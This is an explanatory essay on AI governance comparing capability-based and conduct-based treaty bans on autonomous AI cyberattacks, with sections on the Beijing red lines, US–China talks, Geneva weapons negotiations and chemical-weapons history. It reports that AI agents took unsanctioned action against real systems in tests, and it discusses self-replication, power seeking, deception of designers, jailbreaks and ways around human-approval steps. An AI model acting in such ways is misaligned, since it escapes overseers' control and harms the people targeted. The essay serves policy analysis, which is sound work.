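# Banning the ability or banning the act: two kinds of red line for autonomous AI cyberattacks

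## Two ways to word a ban on autonomous cyberattacks

An autonomous cyberattack is an attack on computer systems that an AI system carries out without a person directing the steps. Scientists and campaigners have proposed that governments ban such attacks by international agreement. They usually call this limit a red line, meaning that the parties agree not to cross it whatever the benefit. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes one such effort, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The call began in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, who urged governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026.

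Agreement that something should be off limits leaves open what a treaty would actually forbid. Two one-sentence drafts mark out the choice:

> No party shall develop or possess an AI system able to carry out a cyberattack without human direction.

> No party shall use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack without human direction.

The ability clause is a capability-based red line, which a party breaks by having the system, even if it never attacks anything. The use clause is a conduct-based red line, which lets a party build and keep the system as long as it doesn't attack with it. A state that built such a system and left it on an isolated machine for ten years would violate the ability clause the whole time without violating the use clause.

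Both drafts bind "parties", which in a treaty normally means states. Companies build most of the strongest AI models, so either draft would also need to require each state to hold its own firms and residents to the rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against AI that far exceeds human abilities, for example, requires each party to prevent the banned development within its borders and jurisdiction.

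### What "without human direction" means

The phrase "autonomous cyberattack" makes sense only if we see a cyberattack as a sequence of steps. A British public-information leaflet, *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, divides most attacks into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. The attacker first studies the target for a weakness, such as an office server running out-of-date software, then finds a way to reach that weakness and gets in. Targets worth attacking are usually networks of many machines, so the intruder often has to spread from the first machine to others before causing the intended effect, such as copying files, locking them for ransom or shutting down a pump.

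Attackers have long automated parts of their attacks. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without a person operating it, but its author fixed its steps in advance, and it generally fails against a network that lacks the flaws it was written for. An AI agent is an AI model that acts on its own through software tools over many steps. A coding agent asked to repair a faulty program will open the files, run the program, read the error, change a line and try again until the fault is gone. An agent attacking a network could work the same way, and so could decide what to try next, which used to require a person. "Without human direction" therefore means that no person chooses the steps between the order and the effect, though a person may well have chosen the target.

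Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. One example is Mythos Preview, which its developer, Anthropic, judged too dangerous for public release in 2026. Csernatoni and Pawlak report in *Autonomous Cyber Operations and Europe's Governance Gap* that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion from start to finish. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which contestants break into a practice system to find a hidden token. It struggled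 against a hardened network with active defenders.

Mythos Preview was "able to carry out a cyberattack without human direction" against the practice network, but probably not, or not reliably, against the defended one. The ability clause specifies no target or standard of difficulty, so two honest readers could disagree about whether Anthropic had broken it. Actual prohibitions have the same gap. Schwab and colleagues examined 127 prohibitions on general-purpose AI and found none that defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. The 2024 Beijing statement, by Western and Chinese scientists, at least sets a level of damage, "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", as worded in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'*.

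Human direction also comes in degrees, which is a difficulty for both clauses. A person who approves every step is directing the attack, but one who reads a summary once a day hardly is, and many arrangements fall in between. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe the boundary between AI-assisted operations and autonomous capability as blurring.

### From research to use

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines arms control as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons. *Space Arms Control* (Su, 2015) lists similar stages for weapons in orbit: research, development, testing, placement and use. For AI, the stages are research, development, testing, possession, deployment and use, and the wording of a clause determines the stage at which a party first violates it.

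| Link | What it involves for an AI attack system | Under the ability clause | Under the use clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Studying how models learn to find software flaws | No violation | No violation |
| Development | Training a model and equipping it with tools until it can complete an attack | Violation | No violation |
| Testing | Setting the system on a practice network | Violation if the system succeeds, since the tester already has it | No violation on the tester's own network |
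| Possession | Keeping the finished system on a server | Violation | No violation |
| Deployment | Giving military operators or customers access to it | Violation | No violation |
| Use | Ordering it to attack someone | Violation | Violation |

A company could break the ability clause before it could know it had done so. Companies that train general-purpose models seldom set out to build an attacker, and they learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. If the model completes an attack in a test, the company has already developed the forbidden system and now possesses it. A fuller version of the clause would have to specify whether the developer must then delete the model, restrict access to it, or report it.

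Drafters can also ban earlier steps. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, parties may not "seek to develop" the forbidden system. Because nobody can be sure at what point further progress would produce it, they also may not do work that materially advances towards it. That wording covers research, which the ability clause as drafted does not restrict.

Weapons treaties have set limits at almost every stage between acquiring a technology and using it in war. Lamberth and Scharre place the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty near the start, since it restricts access to the underlying technology. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions apply later. They prohibit developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but leave the underlying technology unrestricted. Other agreements cap how many weapons each side may hold, and some only restrict how armies may use them in war.

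Outside the military field, governments that have restricted AI have mostly used wording like the use clause. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, among them the European Union, Brazil and India. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, meaning a harmful result regardless of design or intent. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. None of the 127 concerns offensive cyber capability. But the survey left out the United States, China and all defence and national-security instruments, where such a rule would be most likely to exist.

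The two forms also differ in timing. Schwab and colleagues note that a regulator can test for a capability before a model's release but can enforce a use ban only after someone has broken it. Outcome bans have the same delay, since nobody breaks one until the harm has happened.

### What counts as "able"

Developers use safeguards such as filters, refusals, monitoring and access limits. A model may refuse a request to break into a hospital's network, but the same model would try if its refusals were removed. Safeguards leave the underlying ability in place, and people find ways around them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* mentions that security researchers and malicious actors find jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safety filters, through deliberate and intensive search.

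A model whose attack skills are blocked by a filter has a latent capability, an ability that exists, or that somebody could quickly complete, but that is not in use. This makes no difference under the use clause, since a party that launches no attack complies with or without a filter. Under the ability clause, the model's status depends on what "able" means. If it means able with the filters off, any developer whose general coding model is good enough has a banned system, however carefully it guards the model. If it means able as released, a filter makes the system lawful, even a filter that a skilled user could defeat in an afternoon.

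Dual use also complicates an ability clause. A dual-use tool serves both lawful and harmful purposes. For example, software that finds flaws helps both the defenders who fix them and the attackers who exploit them. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a scheme that gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities before the capability spread more widely. An ability clause without exceptions would have denied those defenders the model too. Lamberth and Scharre argue more broadly that AI is closer to electricity than to a discrete weapon such as a submarine, so they expect attempts to contain it to fail.

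A ban on an ability can be narrowed to systems designed for a prohibited use. The international ban on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but sets no limit on a laser's power or any other technical property. Lamberth and Scharre describe this as a ban on intended use, adopted to avoid predicting how the technology would develop, and they count it as successful so far. An equivalent for AI would forbid systems specifically designed to carry out cyberattacks without human direction. It would cover a military program built for that purpose, but not a general-purpose model that picked up the same skills while learning to write software.

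### Two senses of conduct

The use clause also has a difficult word, "use". It clearly applies when a person orders an attack, as when an officer names a foreign ministry's network and an AI agent does the rest. It is harder to apply when someone gives an agent a harmless task and the agent breaks into another organisation's computer as one way to finish it. The person used an AI system, and the system carried out an attack, but on an ordinary reading the person did not use the system *to* attack.

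The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours. Unacceptable behaviours are actions that an AI system must not take, whether or not they serve a human request. The group gives breaking into computer systems as an example, but does not recommend any particular red line. The distinction affects enforcement, because limits on use work mostly through penalties after the event, as limits on human behaviour usually do. To limit system behaviour, a government can also impose design requirements before release.

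Schwab and colleagues record that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. A use clause in its simple form might cover none of them, because no one ordered the agents to attack. Adding a phrase such as "or allow an AI system under its control to carry out" would help by making the party answerable for failing to prevent the attack. Responsibility would have to fall on a person or organisation in any case, because, as Schwab and colleagues observe, legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of legal persons.

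A strict enough rule on behaviour resembles the ability clause. The post on the OECD's site uses surveillance to illustrate the difference between banning a use and banning a behaviour. Under a ban on use, a system can be technically capable of watching public streets, but nobody may deploy it for that. Under a ban on behaviour, the designers must make the system "unable" to do so, even if a user has a legitimate task or someone tries to trick it. The developer would have to prove this in advance, and the post concedes that for many current systems based on large language models the developer probably could not. The words "ability" and "conduct" do not settle whether a system that reliably will not attack is the same as one that cannot.

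### Four questions for any ban

The same four questions apply to an old weapons treaty and a new AI proposal: what the rule forbids, what someone must observe to check compliance, how it treats those who could act but have not, and how it has fared.

The step in the chain at which a party first breaks the rule answers much of the first question and largely determines the answer to the second. Verification means checking that another party is keeping the agreement, as when inspectors visit a base to count missile launchers. Su describes it as gathering evidence and then judging whether the evidence meets a standard. One demanding standard he discusses requires that a check reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for others to respond and deny the violator its benefit.

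To check the ability clause, inspectors would need to examine things that states and companies prefer to hide. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) gives one reason: a secret software flaw loses its value once its holder discloses it, so showing an inspector a tool that relies on it can ruin the tool. To check the use clause, investigators would start from a damaged network and work out who was responsible, for example by tracing an intrusion at a bank through rented servers in several countries to a particular military unit. This is called attribution, and the same paper describes offensive cyber capabilities as readily deniable. An AI agent adds a further problem, since investigators who find the right machine must still work out whether anybody told the agent to attack.

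The two draft clauses differ most on the third question, which is how a rule should treat latent capability. A rule may ignore the ability to act, ban it, or permit it within limits, such as a cap on quantities or a duty to declare what one holds.

Lamberth and Scharre treat the success of arms control as a spectrum. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention has had violators, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked for a time and then collapsed. Compliance is better evidence that a rule works when the parties stood to gain by cheating. Su notes that the treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed banned something of little military value, and Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

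## Proposals for AI: the 2024 Beijing statement and the 2026 US–China understanding

The closest real counterpart to the ability clause is a statement by scientists. On 10 and 11 March 2024, AI researchers and governance experts from China and the West met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about AI's most severe risks. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the group agreed on the statement on the first day and presented it on the second to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". The statement binds no government.

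### What the verbs commit a government to

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, each a sentence or two long. The verb varies among them.

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be | When a system crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | "be able to" copy or improve itself without human approval and help | When it has the skill |
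| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | When it acts |
| Weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction | When somebody else gains from it |
| Cyberattacks | "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | When it has the skill |
| Deception | "be able to" consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other lines | When it has the skill |

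If a government wrote the cyber line into law, the law would apply as soon as a system gained the skill, like the ability clause. The government would therefore have to know what every system in its territory can do, including things nobody has asked it to do. A bank's security team that ran an attack agent against the bank's own network would have the same forbidden system as a criminal gang.

Two qualifiers narrow the red line on cyberattacks. The word "autonomously" excludes tools that need a skilled operator. The condition about serious losses excludes minor attacks, but it also means the government must estimate the damage from attacks that haven't happened. That estimate depends on the target as much as on the system. An agent that can break into an out-of-date server might disrupt a florist's orders for an afternoon or stop a hospital from admitting patients.

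The power-seeking line, by contrast, bans an act. An agent could have every skill it needed to gather money, accounts and computing power and still comply, as long as it didn't use them. To enforce the line, a government would need records of what systems had done and would have to decide what "unduly" means. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* notes that a persuasive answer to a question might count as seeking influence, and so might collecting computing power for a harmless task that a user set. It suggests defining power seeking as an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Under that definition, the ban on an act would still depend on the ability the act creates.

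The scientists did not explain the different verbs. One plausible reason is that almost any capable agent could gather money or influence if it tried, so a ban on that ability would cover nearly every useful system. The ability to carry out a serious cyberattack is more distinct, and once a system has used it, the damage is done.

The cyber and power-seeking lines, though, both apply to the AI system, not its operator. An agent that can shut down a foreign port already violates the Beijing statement by existing, and a general who orders it to do so violates nothing further. None of the statement's five lines corresponds to the use clause.

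The wording shifted in the organisers' own summary, published within a week. They described the scientists as calling for a ban on developing systems that "can" replicate, improve, seek power or deceive, which turns power seeking from an act into an ability. They also described a ban on systems that "enable" people to conduct cyberattacks. Without the word "autonomously", that ban would cover a program that only helps a human hacker write code, which most good coding models could do.

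### Who has to prove it

The scientists placed the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". They suggested doing this through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Under the Beijing cyber line, a developer would have to show that its system can't carry out a prohibited attack, whereas a prosecutor in an ordinary criminal case must show that the defendant committed the crime. If the evidence were inconclusive, the developer would lose.

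There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model, the training records and the engineers, while a regulator starts with none of them. But inability is hard to prove. A model that fails to break into a test network may get further with other tools or more time. To show that a system would not cross the power-seeking line, the developer would have to forecast its behaviour in every situation that users might create.

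The OECD post concedes that developers of many current language models probably couldn't meet such a burden, and gives two reasons. First, developers can't trace why these models produce a given output, so they can't state with high confidence how often a model will cross a line. Second, a better analysis would probably show that the models do cross it, because they learn by imitating large amounts of human material, and imitating people accurately isn't the same as behaving safely. Error rates from ordinary testing are also weak evidence, given how hard people search for jailbreaks.

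The post does not treat this as an objection to the burden. It compares AI to nuclear power, where, before starting a reactor, an operator must show that it is very unlikely to fail, even if the operator doesn't yet know how to design one that safe. A developer who can't do the equivalent must return to the design stage.

If a government applied this literally, it would ban most current frontier models, even those incapable of a serious attack, because their developers couldn't prove they were incapable. The comparison with reactors is stronger on the size of the possible harm than on the evidence. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails and calculate what follows. Developers have no comparable figure for how often a model will fail when clever people try to misuse it.

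The World Economic Forum group set a lower bar. It called formal proof the gold standard but allowed other approaches, including the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A developer could write a safety case for a coding assistant that runs inside a closed network, but this would not satisfy the Beijing cyber line, which concerns what the system can do in any environment.

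The Beijing scientists also proposed ways to enforce their red lines before any attack happened. Governments would register AI models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its domestic rules, so a state that let its companies build a forbidden system would lose trade even if the system had harmed nobody. The scientists wanted reliable tests in place before there was a meaningful risk of crossing the lines. That has not happened for cyberattacks, since Mythos Preview completed its simulated intrusion in 2026 with no agreed threshold in place.

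### Uses, behaviours and what systems "can do"

The World Economic Forum group and the OECD post both refer to the Dialogues and separate uses of AI from behaviours, but they use the word "behaviour" differently. The World Economic Forum group's red line on behaviour forbids an action, while the OECD post's requires a system that is unable to take it. The website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes behaviours as "what the AI systems can do". A diplomat who agreed to "a red line on AI behaviour" could therefore be agreeing to a ban on an act, a guarantee against the act or a ban on an ability.

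The World Economic Forum group's red line on hacking bans an act, "unauthorized system access", so whether a break-in crosses it depends on permission. Thieves and testers hired by a bank may use the same skills to break into its systems, but only the testers have the bank's consent. The group also wanted red lines to apply in all contexts and places, which is difficult for hacking because armed forces and intelligence services do it too. For physical attacks on humans, the group allowed a possible exception for authorised military uses that comply with the laws of war, but it listed no such exception for breaking into computers.

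The Global Call's cyber example mixes the two forms. It would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The words "capable of" determine which agents the rule covers, and "uncontrolled release" is the forbidden act. A developer could build such an agent, test it, keep it and, it seems, lend it to vetted defenders. Publishing the model's parameters so that anyone could run and alter it would plainly break the rule. Many real cases would fall in between, such as a company selling public access behind a filter that refuses attack requests. The campaign has not defined how much control makes a release "controlled".

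The campaign does list what its example should cover at a minimum:

- AI-assisted deception that lets novices steal passwords and other credentials on a mass scale
- autonomous attacks, complete from first step to last, against hardened critical infrastructure
- finding and exploiting unknown software flaws consistently faster than defenders can patch them

The item on hardened infrastructure sets a standard of difficulty, which the ability clause lacks. Mythos Preview might not have met that standard, given its trouble with the defended network. The item on unknown flaws compares the model with defenders, so an unchanged model could cross the line if defenders became slower. The item on stolen credentials doesn't require autonomy.

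The campaign endorses no specific red line, and its examples apply at different stages. One would prohibit developing a system that humans can't immediately shut down if they lose control of it. Another would prohibit deploying systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. The cyber example is the most lenient of these because it permits both development and controlled release. That leniency suits a technology that defenders need, though the campaign does not give this as its reason.

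### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call wants an agreement by the end of 2026 with operational red lines and robust enforcement mechanisms. Under the plan on its website, however, governments would still have to negotiate the treaty after that date. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would begin work on a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a ministerial statement launching them. The campaign hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a list of clear and verifiable ones.

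The campaign's progress account, which runs to mid-2026, lists six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty, but no agreement between governments on red lines. Its signatories have grown to over 300 prominent figures. In November 2026 diplomats produced two results on military AI, an oral understanding between the American and Chinese presidents and a decision in Geneva to keep working on rules for autonomous weapons. Neither comes close to operational rules with enforcement. VOA quotes US President Donald Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The deadline is about a month away and will almost certainly be missed.

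The Future Society, a non-profit that helps run the Global Call, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries for a closed session of the Athens Roundtable conference in London on 4 December 2025. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the participants broadly agreed that waiting for an ambitious treaty was the wrong course. They preferred to put red lines into government purchasing, financing conditions and industry-specific rules.

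They named AI systems that plan attacks autonomously, and that find and exploit unknown flaws, as an unacceptable risk. Yet neither of the cyber red lines they discussed would forbid an autonomous attack or the ability to make one. One would stop companies from deploying models that can coordinate through hidden messages. The other would keep outside companies' models away from sensitive datasets and infrastructure until the models had passed a security audit. This second one limits what a system can reach, and it might protect a power company that was about to install a model in its control room. It would do little against an agent attacking from outside, because the agent would be trying to get in without permission.

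### Why national rules don't match the debate

Schwab and colleagues argue that states can close gaps in their own rules before there is an "international agreement on which GPAI [general-purpose AI] capabilities to prohibit." They assume that the international debate is about capabilities, but most of the national prohibitions they counted forbid uses.

Part of the explanation is that these countries host no frontier developer. A model acquires its abilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them, so a government that sees only the products has little control over the abilities. Schwab and colleagues also found that the evaluation bodies in these countries can observe models but almost never have the power to act on what they find. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the survey legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. These governments would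 have to create that requirement, and give somebody the power to enforce it, before they could apply an ability ban at home.

The survey discusses a sceptical argument by Anton Leicht, who thinks such states should concentrate on how companies deploy AI. In his view, international instruments can't bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. Schwab and colleagues answer that these states can still build the systems a treaty would need, such as testing and incident reporting. On either view, the United States and China would have to accept any ban on an ability before it could affect most of the strongest models.

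### Human authority over the attack

The US and Chinese governments have mostly discussed conduct rather than capability, out of worry that a machine could start a war by accident. In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai set out proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in a US–China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the danger they have in mind. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

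Sisson proposed that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell an accidental attack from a deliberate one. Jiang proposed red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

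"Initiate" and "autonomously" lead to different rules. Suppose an officer orders an agent to black out a city, and the agent then chooses every step itself. This is an autonomous cyberattack, but the officer has followed Sisson's rule because a human initiated it. Under a rule for power grids worded like Jiang's, the officer might be in violation, depending on whether "autonomously" refers to the order or to the steps. Jiang anticipated this kind of problem and asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries couldn't use the same phrase to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

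He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts this would work. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the balloon incident of February 2023, and she expects them to stay silent until top leaders decide how to respond, which may take days.

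The rule on human authority would also give governments a reason not to use the hotline if it carried penalties. A government that called to explain that its AI had attacked on its own would be reporting that it had broken the rule.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. But at a summit later in September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) does not give a threshold for what counts as an incident or describe what each side would have to report.

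Most of this concerns conduct or its consequences, but one item touches on ability. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would help anyone later trying to agree on what "able" means, but exchanging them doesn't oblige either country to give up a model that does well on the tests.

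### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving more than one version of the rule. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

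A rule for any military decision would cover even an agent's choice of which enemy computer to scan first, while a rule for major operations would not. The version about launching resembles Sisson's, since a person could approve the launch and leave the rest to the machine. Being "involved" is also weaker than having sole authority, because someone who is briefed while the system decides is in a sense involved.

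Each version leaves out many autonomous cyberattacks, including all those by criminals. An intelligence agency that used an AI agent to copy files from a foreign ministry could argue that this was not a military action, or at least not a major one. Disabling a country's power grid would probably count as major, but nobody has published a definition of the term.

The understanding may not exist on paper, since VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The leaders did put something else in writing that day. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) describes a joint declaration in which Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. The public evidence for the AI understanding is Bessent's account and Trump's press conference remark, reported in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026),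 that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". An oral commitment can still matter between two leaders who meet several times a year, but other officials have no text to consult to check whether a particular operation would break it.

Bessent also said that the United States must stay ahead in AI, and that the understanding was compatible with this because keeping humans involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". According to Frudd, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. A rule about conduct allows the United States to pursue both AI leadership and this military expansion, whereas the Beijing cyber line could have required one or both countries to stop developing some of their strongest models.

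### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed human control of physical weapons for more than a decade, so their talks give some idea of how a written rule might fare. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They cover lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making those choices. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that people define these weapons by what they do rather than how they look, and that not all of them use AI. The talks do not cover programs that attack computers.

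The treaty's members met in Geneva in the same week as the Shenzhen summit and finished on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

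Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the drafts through the final days. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main words were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Supporters of a treaty then accepted "an instrument" in place of "protocol". A draft at about two in the morning on Saturday still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

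Løvold, who works for Lex International, an organisation that wanted a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. The Cyprus Mail report puts more weight on Russia's opposition. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* also reports that both opposed a binding measure, so the two countries seem to have agreed on the substance even if Russia did most of the blocking at the end.

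The conference did adopt a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu told reporters that the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted countries to conclude such a treaty by the end of 2026, which was also the Global Call's deadline. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

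The Geneva outcome suggests that a conduct rule can be hard to agree on even though it leaves each side its technology. The states most reluctant to accept a binding rule included major arms producers, and Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". Two leaders can state a principle of human control in an interview or a press conference without settling who decides whether a party has kept to it, which the Geneva text would have started to settle.

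### A system that can switch

Agreement on human control would still leave the most dangerous systems lawful. Developers can build human control into an attack agent with an approval step. The agent proposes an action, such as trying a stolen password on a mail server, and the surrounding software holds it until an operator agrees. If someone removes the approval step, or sets the software to approve everything, the same model with the same tools will go from one action to the next alone.

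A state complies with a rule of human control as long as it keeps the agent's pause for human approval in place. Under that rule it can still build the agent, give it to its cyber command and rehearse without the pause on its own practice network. By the terms of the ability clause, it already has the forbidden system. Its breakout time, the time it would need to move from permitted to forbidden operation, may be no longer than it takes to change a setting. A commander would be most tempted to change that setting in a war or crisis, because an agent that waits for a person at every step is slower.

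The country under attack would have little chance of noticing, because it would see the traffic on its own network but not the attacker's approval screen. According to the Anews article on killer robots, public information does not always establish how far humans took part in an attack, even with physical weapons. Participants in the Athens Roundtable described another way around the rule, in which the pause stays on but the operator approves each step without examining it. They thought inspectors would always find it difficult to tell such "rubber-stamping" from real control, and they expected governments to claim that superficial oversight was enough.

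Some proposals in the autonomous weapons debate go further than a rule on use. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that humans cannot meaningfully control. The ban on uncontrollable weapons covers a kind of system, but it would allow an AI agent with a working approval step, because that agent is controllable. Drafters could instead require that nobody be able to remove the approval step. That would be a rule about what the system can do, and the developer would have to prove that the system meets it. The proof would be especially hard for an AI agent, because anyone who holds the model's parameters can write new software around it without the approval step.

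## Chemical weapons and landmines: bans on use, then bans on possession

For most of the twentieth century, governments promised not to use poison gas but could still stockpile it. They later banned possession as well, so gas is a rare case in which both kinds of red line have applied to the same technology.

An earlier ban on use had failed. Delegates to the 1899 peace conference at The Hague outlawed asphyxiating gases in war, but the great powers all held limited stocks of chemical weapons in 1914, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013). From 1915 both sides used gas heavily. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a summary by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, puts the toll at more than 100,000 deaths and more than a million casualties.

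### A one-page promise in 1925

In May 1925, delegates met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade. The United States proposed banning the export of gas intended for war, which would have limited who could acquire it. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how that plan broke down. Many war gases had ordinary industrial uses, and the delegates had no good way to tell which exports were meant for war. The ban would also have left countries without a chemical industry unable to buy gas while their rivals went on making it. The military delegates agreed almost unanimously that a trade ban had little value unless everyone also gave up using gas.

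A smaller conference in Washington had run into the same problem three years earlier. Its experts concluded that nobody could prohibit or supervise research into new gases. Most also thought it impractical to limit how much gas a country made, because peacetime industry needed several of the same chemicals.

The Geneva delegates therefore banned the act. Their Protocol condemns "the use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", along with similar liquids, materials and devices, and extends the prohibition to "bacteriological methods of warfare". It doesn't restrict developing, making or storing these weapons.

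The parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders explains that this made the Protocol a contract. If one side in a war used gas, the other could reply with gas, and a party had no obligations to states that hadn't joined, colonies or insurgent groups. Many governments stated these limits in reservations, which are conditions a state attaches when it joins a treaty. France declared in 1926 that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would cease to bind it towards any enemy that broke the rule or whose allies did. Britain, the Soviet Union and Iraq entered similar reservations. According to NTI, the result was generally an agreement not to use these weapons first.

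Because members of the Protocol could reserve the right to retaliate with gas, they had a defensible reason to keep stocks of it.

It also left them arguing over what counted as gas. Britain said in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas, but in 1970 it exempted CS, the tear gas American forces were using in Vietnam, on the ground that CS was not harmful to humans. The year before, the UN General Assembly had voted 80 to 3, with the United States opposed, that international law prohibited all chemical agents in war. NTI notes that the Protocol has no verification provisions, since its drafters wrote a rule of warfare and not an arms control agreement.

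### Two wars under the Protocol

The best evidence in the Protocol's favour is that the major powers did not use gas against each other's armies or cities in the Second World War. The historian Richard Overy examines this evidence in EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied planning. Britain and the United States agreed to use gas only in retaliation, but they considered breaking that rule several times. Churchill considered using gas against a German landing in 1940, and American planners discussed it in 1945 as a way to reduce the cost of invading Japan. The Royal Air Force listed German cities to attack with gas if Germany used it first. Overy concludes that legal restraint was one stated motive, but that other motives mattered more.

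Fear of reprisal was one reason Germany held back from gas warfare in World War II. In May 1942 Churchill threatened on the radio to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, as The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* recounts. There were also practical reasons. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) notes that Germany was increasingly short of raw materials and could not yet deliver its new agents as weapons. Early victories with conventional weapons also made gas less necessary.

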